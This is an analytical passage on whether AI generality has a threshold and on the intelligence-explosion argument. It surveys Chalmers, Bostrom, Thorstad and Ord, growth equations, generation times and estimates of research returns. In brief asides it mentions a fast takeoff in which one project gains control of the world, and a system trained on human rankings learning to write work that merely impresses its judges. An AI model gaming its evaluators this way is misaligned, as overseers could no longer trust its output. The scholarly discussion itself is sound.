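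Both measures began rising faster in 2024, when companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that the tests themselves might explain both accelerations. Many benchmarks introduced since then consist of long reasoning problems, on which a small gain in reliability at each step produces a large gain in the score, as in the 20-step task. METR's suite similarly shifts from very short software actions to longer tasks, and its trend becomes steeper at about that point. The evidence for this explanation is far from conclusive, since the new models may also have been a real advance.

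Neither measure gives much evidence that generality is all-or-nothing, but they couldn't easily rule that out. Most of their tasks resemble work that developers already train models to do, so a system could improve on both without getting better at learning unfamiliar things.

### Telling a threshold from a steep slope

A large gap in ability between two released models is weak evidence of a threshold, because development may have passed through every level in between. Researchers could fill in the gap by saving copies of a model throughout its training and testing each one many times on the same unfamiliar tasks, with credit for partial success. If ability rises steeply but continuously, copies saved closer together will have closer scores, whereas a sharp threshold would leave a gap that got no smaller. Training changes a network in small steps, so in practice the test would measure how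 much training the transition takes.

Comparing unrelated tasks would be more revealing. If one property makes a system general, the copy that suddenly becomes better at learning new games should also become better at learning new machinery and new languages. If generality is instead a collection of skills, they should improve at different times. Du and colleagues found that some abilities had a clear starting point and others didn't, which looks more like a collection, but they didn't test how well models learn from experience in unfamiliar environments.

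One commenter on the *Least Forgiving Take* predicted that a good test of adaptability would show continuous improvement from a modest starting point, not a leap from nothing to human level. Results on ARC-AGI-3 have roughly followed this pattern so far. After the first results, the record rose to 7.8 per cent and then 30.16, and Astra has since scored 62.7.

Harder tests would withhold existing knowledge from the model. Shah suggested removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data and then giving the model the problems that led people to create the field. The essay considers training a model only on what people knew up to a certain date and asking it for later discoveries, but finds it difficult to choose the period. One year may be too easy, because many of the next year's discoveries may only combine known ideas, which is easier for a model that has read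 everything than for a human specialist. The period from 1940 to 2020 would be too hard, because its discoveries would defeat most people, whom the essay considers generally intelligent.

Testing several models over many periods would reduce this difficulty. If progress is continuous, each new model should manage slightly longer periods than the last, whereas if there is a threshold, one model should manage much longer periods than its predecessors. Whether a model has rediscovered complexity theory doesn't depend on the units of a scale, so this test would also follow the advice in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* to track specific milestones instead of combining everything into one number.

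Defenders of a threshold also need to specify what a system below it can't do. Soares says he might change his mind if AI reached certain capabilities without a sharp left turn, but he doesn't name them. He also concedes that people who doubt his model will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. The *Least Forgiving Take* is more specific. It claims that a system without general intelligence can't contribute novel results to research. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has since proved the cycle double cover conjecture. If the proof is correct and does more than recombine known ideas, then either Sol crossed the threshold without an obvious break in its capabilities, or original mathematics doesn't require crossing it.

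## The intelligence-explosion argument, premise by premise

Progress in AI could run away even if no system crossed a generality threshold, because AI systems would only have to be good at improving AI. But the conclusion of the best-known argument for runaway progress is that the resulting machines would surpass people at everything. If that is right, crossing the singularity threshold would also lead to generality.

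### From Good to Bostrom

Good opened his paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought this machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion and would be the last thing people needed to invent. He expected it by 2000, and believed its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. He was wrong about the date and apparently about the need for this understanding, since engineers have trained very capable systems without much insight into how people think. Neither mistake affects the argument, which concerns what such a machine could do once it existed.

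The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name, in a 1983 opinion article and a more influential essay of 1993. He emphasised that people can't foresee what will happen in a world shaped by minds much more intelligent than their own. This claim differs from Good's because a single jump to superhuman intelligence, with no further improvement, would be enough to make the future hard to predict. Some questions are still easier to answer than others, just as a beginner can predict that a chess engine will win without being able to predict its moves.

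In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) divided Good's argument into three steps. The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human, probably within centuries. The second is that AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades. The third is that, within further decades, AI will exceed the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Each step assumes that no obstacle, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities.

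Chalmers's argument for getting from human-level to superhuman AI relies on an "extendible method", a way of making AI that its makers can easily improve to get more intelligent AI. Human reproduction is not obviously extendible, because parents have no obvious way to improve it that would produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron is not obviously extendible either, because a more accurate simulation of the same brain is no more intelligent. He expected machine learning to be extendible, because engineers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

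Development has broadly gone that way, but a method can extend some abilities further than others. Suppose a system learns law by imitating lawyers, and learns mathematics by having a program check its proofs. More training can take its mathematics beyond anything people have shown it, because the program will accept a correct proof that nobody has thought of. No such program can check whether its legal advice is better than the best lawyer's. The same method may therefore work past human level in mathematics but not in law.

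Chalmers bases the step to far greater intelligence on what he calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that a system's ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to its own intelligence. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows a hundredfold after 49 generations.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced this thesis with a ratio, which Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines in detail:

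rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, its own intelligence adds to the optimisation power, so growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold within 18 months and then approaches infinity.

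Good, Chalmers and Bostrom differ in detail, but the full argument comes to this:

1. Intelligence is a single quantity that can grow.
2. Designing AI is among the tasks that greater intelligence improves.
3. Each gain in intelligence enables another that is proportionately at least as large.
4. Nothing halts the process early.
5. A machine at the end of the process surpasses people across the board.

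### Whether there is one thing to grow

Chalmers concedes that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails for some rescaling of it. Suppose that successive generations of AI score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the percentage gains shrink from 100 to 50 to 33. The proportionality thesis is then true on the original scale but false on the logarithmic one. Chalmers responds that the scale has to match the intuitive notion of intelligence, but people have no intuitive way to assign numbers to machines far beyond human ability.

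He also offers a version of the argument that does not depend on general intelligence, a single quantity behind every mental ability. It needs only one ability that helps a system build systems with more of the same ability, and he suggests programming. The question of scale remains, and this version shows at most that programming ability will explode. The claim about other abilities needs separate support. Thorstad is willing to grant that general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level, because he thinks the argument fails anyway.

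### Whether greater intelligence makes better designers

Good's machine is, by definition, better than people at designing machines. For any other machine, the link between intelligence and design ability needs evidence. Thorstad observes that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing intelligent systems.

A system can also contribute to AI design without being very intelligent overall. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists early cases of AI contributing to AI research, including a system that designed a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computation in a neural network, so this was a real contribution, but the system could do almost nothing else. Both observations favour the version of the argument that starts from programming ability, because that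 version doesn't assume that the best designer is the most intelligent system overall.

Good's inference has another gap. His machine surpasses any one person, but thousands of people might have worked together to build it, using the results of many more. A machine slightly better than the best of them could not replace them all unless it worked very fast or ran in many copies. This gap is probably easy to close, because a company with enough chips to train a model can usually run many copies of it.

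### Whether the gains keep up

To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers argues that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer where an average human would have designed nothing of importance. He infers that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might well lead to an increase of much more than 10 per cent in the next generation.

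Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains will continue over many generations. The example also switches between intelligence and design ability. If the argument is about design ability alone, it isn't clear that Turing's machines had any, or that his advantage over an average person was small, since what he designed is evidence that it was large. These objections seem decisive against the example, but the thesis could still be true.

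The thesis is also stronger than the conclusion requires. Chalmers considers a series in which a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then to 2.5 per cent, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. If the first gain were 10 per cent and each later gain were 99 per cent as large as the one before, intelligence would still grow a hundredfold. This would take 65 generations, compared with 49 if every gain were 10 per cent, and intelligence would level off at about 17,000 times its starting level. To refute the argument by appealing to diminishing returns, a critic therefore has to show that they diminish quickly.

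Thorstad thinks the burden of proof is on defenders of the singularity hypothesis. In his reading, the hypothesis predicts accelerating growth that lasts until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, and most defenders expect faster growth. Extrapolating from a period of fast growth isn't enough. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now projected to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

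Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever works on it.

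This is good evidence that a fixed amount of research effort achieves less and less, but the amount of effort isn't fixed in an intelligence explosion. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years (Moore's law) because companies increased their research effort enough to offset the falling returns. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would supply the additional effort. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

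Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities engineers have managed to increase, such as computing power. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent.

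The chess result depends on the scale used, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains. Chess ratings use Elo points, a logarithmic scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds grow exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's evidence but does little to help defenders of the intelligence-explosion hypothesis. Anyone who claims that intelligence is growing exponentially also has to justify their choice of scale, and Thorstad asks defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that would support it.

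### Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect that improving AI will stay easy for long enough to produce an explosion. Thorstad accepts that some of them describe plausible events, such as engineers simplifying the first simulated brain so that it runs faster, training a system on the whole Library of Congress, or adding better hardware. But he sees no reason to expect any of these to lead all the way to superintelligence. People already have access to the Library of Congress, for example, and it has not made them superintelligent.

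Bostrom also suggests that a single clever idea in software might be enough, or that a system might start to improve rapidly once it was good enough at general reasoning to work on itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions only restate the hypothesis. He is right that describing how rapid improvement could happen is not evidence that it will.

Bostrom's historical argument is more substantial. Suppose a constant amount of effort doubles the capacity of computers every 18 months. Early on, 18 months of this effort adds 1,000 transistors to a chip that has 1,000. Much later, it adds a million to a chip that has a million, so each additional transistor takes a thousandth of the effort. Bostrom infers that a system's recalcitrance is inversely proportional to its capability. If an AI's own work then adds to the optimisation power, growth becomes explosive.

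Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant and that transistors are not intelligence. The point about effort matters less than he suggests. If transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, they grew about three-million-fold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per additional transistor still fell by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware rose. This is true of the effort needed for each doubling, but Bostrom's ratio measures the effort needed for each additional unit.

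His other, more important point is that if eighteen times the effort produced the same number of Elo points per year, recalcitrance measured in Elo points rose eighteenfold. The history of computing therefore supports Bostrom on one scale and Thorstad on another, and neither has shown which scale tracks the ability to improve AI.

### Whether anything stops the process early

One step that is hard to improve can limit a whole process, even when the other steps can improve a lot. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm that spends nine-tenths of its time on parts that engineers can speed up. However fast those parts become, the whole can run at most ten times faster. Improving AI also involves mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and he doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Hardware also faces physical and financial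 limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes chips harder to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

The algorithm example shows that a bottleneck can limit the speed of a process, but a tenfold increase is still enormous, and it would recur in each generation. Physical limits are real, but we can't infer from their existence how far away they are. Chalmers considers it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. If there is much room above the human level, an explosion could change the world completely before it reached any physical limit.

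The same answer applies to an argument from the planet's history. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* observes that the Earth still exists in its current form, so every self-reinforcing process in its history has hit some limit before running completely out of control. But some of those limits took effect very late. The bacteria that first released oxygen multiplied until they had transformed the atmosphere, and people spread from one continent to nearly all the others.

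Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation is more likely to prevent an explosion than a lack of ability. People might decide not to build superhuman AI, or governments might forbid it. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, when he discussed this with them, that the American government would not try to prevent it, for fear that a foreign power would get there first. AI systems might also choose not to build successors, either because their makers had designed them that way or because they judged that successors would not serve their interests. A single system strongly motivated to build more intelligent successors could restart the process, but others might be able to stop it if it wasn't the first of its kind.

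### Retreating to a slower explosion

Thorstad's critics can reply that he has refuted only the most extreme version of the hypothesis. His objections are strongest against growth that keeps accelerating across many orders of magnitude, especially Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which takes minutes, hours or days. Someone can accept nearly everything he says and still expect AI to speed up research tenfold for five years, producing 50 years of progress at the old pace, before running into limits.

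*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* agrees with the philosophical critics that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that recursive self-improvement could credibly change the capabilities of large AI models quickly and by enough to matter for safety.

In the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that people keep retreating to weaker versions of the argument when critics challenge them. Defending a weaker claim is fine, as long as its defenders also give up the conclusions that depend on the stronger one. For example, Bostrom argued that the first project to reach superintelligence would probably gain control of the world before any other could catch up. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give rival projects time to compete and everyone else time to react.

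An intelligence explosion that stops early might also not produce an AI that is better than people at everything, because the abilities that had improved by then need not include all the abilities people have.

### Whether a brilliant AI researcher would be good at everything else

Good needed no argument for this step, because he assumed a machine that was superior at everything before the explosion began. His argument doesn't address what would happen if the first machine were superior only at AI research.

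Chalmers treats this as a separate question about two abilities. G is the ability that explodes, such as programming, and H is one that people care about for its own sake, such as doing science, waging war or making peace. An explosion in G produces an explosion in H only if the two are connected. The connection can be loose, since he requires only that a large enough increase in G will bring H to any given level. Suppose that G has to grow a thousandfold for H to grow a hundredfold. If G grows 10 per cent a generation, H will take 73 generations to grow a hundredfold, instead of the 49 it would take if it grew as fast as G.

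But even a loose connection of this kind is a strong assumption, because H might level off. Suppose H starts at 1 and follows the formula 2 − 1/G. When programming ability has grown a hundredfold, H has reached only 1.99, and it will never reach 2, however much programming ability grows.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warns that artificial systems might not show the same pattern, and recent systems give his warning some support. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games despite its reported success in mathematics. Chalmers replies that his argument only needs the abilities to go together in some type of system that people or machines could build. This reasonably answers the claim that an all-round superior system is impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone would build one, since companies in a race might prefer the type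 of system that improves fastest at AI research.

#### Unlimited computing power

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the same doubt about models in which computational efficiency explodes. If efficiency became infinite, so that any calculation took no time or resources, a computer could play perfect chess, find the shortest route through any number of cities and search through every proof of any given length. These tasks all have exact rules that determine whether an answer is right. Many other tasks don't, and according to the paper, today's designs and training environments would probably not succeed at those even with unlimited computing power.

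The paper also shows how a measure of ability can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system fails at one task in ten, then at one in a thousand, and finally at none. The average number of tasks it completes between failures rises from about ten to about a thousand, and then to infinity. On a graph this would look like a singularity, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at one type of task. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfect at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests, but it might still be poor at learning from few examples or remembering what it had learned.

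#### Work that nobody can check

Much of the recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the system learns from the result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that performance may level off in fields where programs can't check the answers.

Large parts of AI research suit this kind of learning. A researcher can measure how fast a training run goes, how well a model predicts text and how many test problems it solves. A system could try 1,000 changes overnight and keep those that improved these measurements. But if it drafted 1,000 constitutions for a new country, no program could pick the best. Human judges could rank them. Since people can often recognise work that is better than they could produce, training on their rankings might make the system better than the best human authors. It might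 also teach the system to write constitutions that merely impress the judges.

This contrast probably exaggerates how narrow an automated AI researcher could be. AI research involves deciding which experiments are worth running and interpreting ambiguous results, and tests of open-ended research suggest that these are among the hardest parts to automate. If the research can't advance without such judgement, a system that does all of it without human help must have that judgement, some of which would probably be useful in other fields. But a much narrower system could keep the process going if the research can advance without it. So the harder AI research is to automate completely, the more general a system that can do it all is likely to be.

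But even good research judgement might not transfer to politics. An AI researcher who backs a bad idea usually finds out within weeks, while people who write a constitution may not live to see its main flaw. A system could develop excellent judgement from thousands of quick failures, yet have little to learn from in a field where failures are rare and take a long time to show.

#### Knowledge that takes time

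Experiments on AI systems run on computers, so faster hardware and better software can shorten them, but medical experiments take place in bodies. Suppose a new drug needs five years of laboratory research and five years of trials. An AI that did the research in an afternoon would almost halve the total. Further improvements to the AI could save no more than the rest of that afternoon unless they also shortened the trials. A perfect simulation of the human body would remove the need for trials, but nobody has made the measurements it would require. AI research could therefore speed up enormously while medicine became only about twice as fast.

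People have to wait for the trials as well, so a machine could still become better than them at medicine. Slow experiments only limit how far ahead it could get. They are a stronger objection to the claim that an AI could adapt to any situation, since some problems have to be solved before an experiment could finish.

People have an advantage where they know things that no machine has had a chance to learn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that existing training data lack a lot of information, especially knowledge that people can't put into words or that depends on context. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to say why. More computing power won't extract this knowledge from text that doesn't contain it. But an AI could collect some of it by working alongside nurses, and 1,000 copies that pooled their observations could gather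 1,000 years of experience in a year. So the human advantage might last for years after an explosion in AI research, but there is no obvious reason it would be permanent.

#### Building a more general successor

Chalmers argues that a superhuman AI researcher doesn't have to be good at other things, as long as it can build systems that are. For instance, he doesn't expect great designers to be especially happy, but they might be able to design happy systems. People have already done something similar in chess, where programmers who would lose to any grandmaster have written programs that beat every grandmaster.

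This answer works well when the obstacle is the design of existing systems. If today's neural networks need too many examples or forget old skills, a better researcher might find a design that doesn't. It could also aim directly at generality, because the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks is partly measurable. A system good at raising scores could try to raise its successor's score on a test like ARC-AGI-3 with a much wider variety of tasks.

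It works less well when nobody can check the results. The chess programmers could count wins, but a designer trying to build a successor that writes wiser constitutions couldn't tell whether its latest attempt was an improvement. It could train the successor in fields with clear answers and hope that good judgement carried over. Training often doesn't carry over in this way, though it sometimes does, as it did from web data to robot control in RT-2.

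A successor AI would also need observations that no one has made yet, though it might need fewer of them. A better-designed drug trial could reach a reliable result with 100 patients instead of 1,000, and an early sign in the blood might replace some of the waiting. But some of the evidence on whether a drug is safe after five years would still take five years to collect.

Chalmers allows that the other abilities may appear in separate offshoots and not in the main line of AI researchers. A system could then build many specialists without having any of their skills itself. Together the specialists might surpass people at every task. A system that could build a new one whenever it needed to would be close to generally adaptable, much as a chess player can match an engine by using one on a laptop.

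How close depends on how long each specialist takes to build and what it has to learn on the job. Suppose the AI in charge of the unfamiliar power plant can design and train an expert plant operator in ten minutes. The new operator may know far more about boilers and valves than any engineer, and may think of a safer way to find out what valve seven does. But it still has only the readings from this plant, and it has to wait an hour for the boiler to respond to each adjustment.

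## How strong self-improvement must be to produce a singularity

AI progress accelerates if better systems add to the supply of research faster than discoveries get harder to make. Economists describe this balance with an equation that gives the singularity threshold an exact value.

### The standard growth equation

Let A be some measure of AI capability. The standard model of recursive self-improvement is

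dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A is rising, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly the rate depends on the current level of A. When r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. When r is below 1, that percentage falls as A rises, and when r is above 1, the percentage increases and growth is super-exponential.

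The threshold is therefore r = 1. Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 1:

| r | A at time 4 | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 19 | 15 per cent longer than the one before |
| 1 | About 55 | Always the same |
| 1.2 | 3,125 | 13 per cent shorter than the one before |

When r is 1.2, the first doubling takes 0.65 units of time, and later doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 5 units. A reaches about 312 million at time 4.9 and passes every finite level before time 5, which makes the growth singular. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares this growth to the infinities in some physical models, from which physicists conclude that something the model leaves out must take over before the infinity is reached.

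Such a model can still fit a long stretch of history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size. That corresponds to an r of 2, and the pattern roughly held until growth slowed in the twentieth century.

### Why r depends on duplication and difficulty

Ord derives r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

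dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 62 per cent. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research labour stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by 29 per cent.

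With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1. AI can raise it because research on AI produces more researchers. Let A now be the amount of research labour that an AI system supplies per unit of computing power, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AI systems do all the research, the total labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

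dA/dt = δC^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant that takes the place of k. The exponent is r = 1 + λ − β, so r is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β.

With a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the AI labour, which speeds up progress by 62 per cent. Ideas also become harder to find, which offsets part of that gain and leaves the growth rate 15 per cent higher than before. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.7, r is 0.8 and the growth rate falls with each doubling, even though a growing number of AI systems do all the work. Complete automation of AI research is therefore not enough for runaway growth.

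### Accelerating growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord shows that this is a result of raising A to a fixed power, which is only one of many ways to model the feedback. Another is

dA/dt = A log A

This might apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one learned a little from the others, so that each researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of A. The percentage growth rate would keep rising and A would overtake every exponential, but A would still be finite on every date.

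This is because once A has doubled n times from 1, the next doubling takes about 1/n units of time. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take forever. But when r is 1.2, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the last, so the total time is finite.

Growth without a singularity can, for a time, be faster than growth with one. Starting from 2, the equation with the logarithm takes A to about 27 quadrillion by time 4, while the standard equation with an r of 1.2 takes it only to about 570,000. The standard equation's curve overtakes the other just before it goes to infinity at about time 4.35.

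Ord thinks AI progress would need some luck to follow an equation like this, since even a little duplication or extra difficulty would slow it down. But the range of cases in which growth accelerates without a singularity becomes much wider once the model includes the time each improvement takes.

### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every gain in capability, however small, immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, if AI systems find a better training method, a company has to train a new model with it before that model can join the research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. A similar delay occurs when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the noise gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. A delay that short makes little difference, but a round of AI development can take months.

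If the generation time is fixed, no gain is large enough to produce a singularity. Suppose capability starts at 2 and squares every year. It is about 4.3 billion after five years, and after ten it is a number with 309 digits. It is still finite, because only ten steps have taken place and each has added a finite amount.

A singularity requires infinitely many steps before a fixed date. Ord proves that it occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round of one loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Its generation times add up to infinity, so it has no singularity. In another loop, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This loop has a singularity after about 101 years, even though its A is far below the first loop's for nearly all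 of that time.

Ray Solomonoff described a more natural case in 1985. Suppose AI systems take over the research that makes computers faster, and every doubling of speed takes the same amount of research. The first doubling takes 24 months. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the second takes 12 months, the third takes 6, and so on. Since 24 + 12 + 6 + … = 48, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

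But some part of the process, such as making the new chips, probably takes a minimum amount of time. The table shows how many times faster computers would be than at the start.

| Month | No feedback | Feedback, no minimum | One-month minimum | Six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 42 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 48 | 4 | Infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 60 | 4 | – | 262,144 | 64 |

If each doubling takes at least one month, the singularity disappears and the curve becomes an ordinary exponential that doubles every month. Computers still become about 250,000 times faster in five years, compared with only 64 times faster if the minimum is six months. For most practical purposes, the length of the minimum matters more than the absence of a singularity.

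Solomonoff's other assumption, that each doubling takes the same amount of research, underestimates the research needed. Semiconductor research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, which means each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With this correction, each doubling would take 57 per cent as long as the last, and the singularity would move from month 48 to month 56. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, every doubling would take 24 months, which corresponds to the r = 1 threshold. The correction still leaves out the rising cost of chip factories.

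Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but those improvements would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. A better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a training run alone can take three months or more. Companies could shorten generation times by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far either approach can go.

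Ord finds it plausible that growth would first be exponential at an ordinary rate, while human researchers do the work. As AI systems took over, the loop would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually it would level off. The super-exponential phase would be a transition between two steady growth rates.

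### A threshold that doesn't depend on intelligence

An epidemic spreads when each infected person infects more than one other, on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

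Suppose a gain could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit gets through review, testing and training. If the gain also makes further progress 5 per cent harder, R is 0.6 × 10/5, or 1.2. If human reviewers then fall behind and only 40 per cent gets through, R drops to 0.8. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold in either direction with the same AI, by changing how it checks AI-written work. This counts against the common view that the singularity threshold is a particular level of intelligence.

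More chips or more researchers speed up progress in Burtsev's basic model, but they don't change R, so rapid progress doesn't prove that improvements are amplifying themselves. Self-amplification can also be present when progress is slow, because just above the threshold it is so gradual that it is hard to notice.

The length of the cycle also limits how fast amplification can happen. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain can grow by at most 50% every six months. If σ rises as good ideas run out, R can fall back below 1, so amplification may be temporary.

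Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each picks up improvements from the other that add 0.4. Their joint reproduction number is 1.1. Improvements spread between laboratories through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, so measurements inside one company could miss a runaway process across the industry.

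### Ceilings

A curve can also stop short of a singularity because there is a limit to how high A can go. The simplest way to include one is to subtract a term that starts out tiny:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling here. If A starts at 1, k is 1 and K is 1,000, A is 52 at time 4, compared with 55 for exponential growth without a ceiling. At time 10, A is 957, compared with about 22,000. Someone with data only up to time 4 could hardly tell there was a ceiling.

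Ord lists several points at which an intelligence explosion could stop before reaching the limits of intelligence itself, though writers on the subject sometimes assume it would continue that far. The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip it runs on. The starting system may also have flaws that its successors inherit. Even past these limits, the energy supply would be a constraint, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and the others are far away.

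Growth may be dangerous even if it stops well short of a singularity. Ord points out that AI could be dangerous if it merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### Why measurements can't settle the matter

Chalmers conceded that his argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Claims of a singularity depend less on the choice of scale than claims of mere acceleration do, because if a measure A passes every finite level before some date, log A does too. Scales with a maximum, such as the percentage of answers a system gets right, are exceptions.

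A singularity is also harder to detect, because whether one occurs depends on the whole future course of the feedback, which no finite stretch of data can reveal. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year. This growth would be super-exponential but would not produce a singularity, because the growth rate rises only by a fixed amount each month.

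Even if the model were exactly right, it would be difficult to fit near the threshold. In the standard equation, A reaches 47 by time 4 if r is 0.98, 55 if r is 1, and 65 if r is 1.02. A small error in k could hide these differences, yet only the curve with an r of 1.02 has a singularity, which occurs at time 50.

Ord still treats a measured r above 1 as some evidence of an explosion, and an r below 1 as some evidence against one. He recommends also tracking how r changes and how far the generation time can fall. Companies could report the latter fairly easily, because they know how long their training runs take.

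### Estimates of the returns to research

Most researchers who have tried to measure the feedback estimate the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

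Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. Taking logarithms, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
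| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

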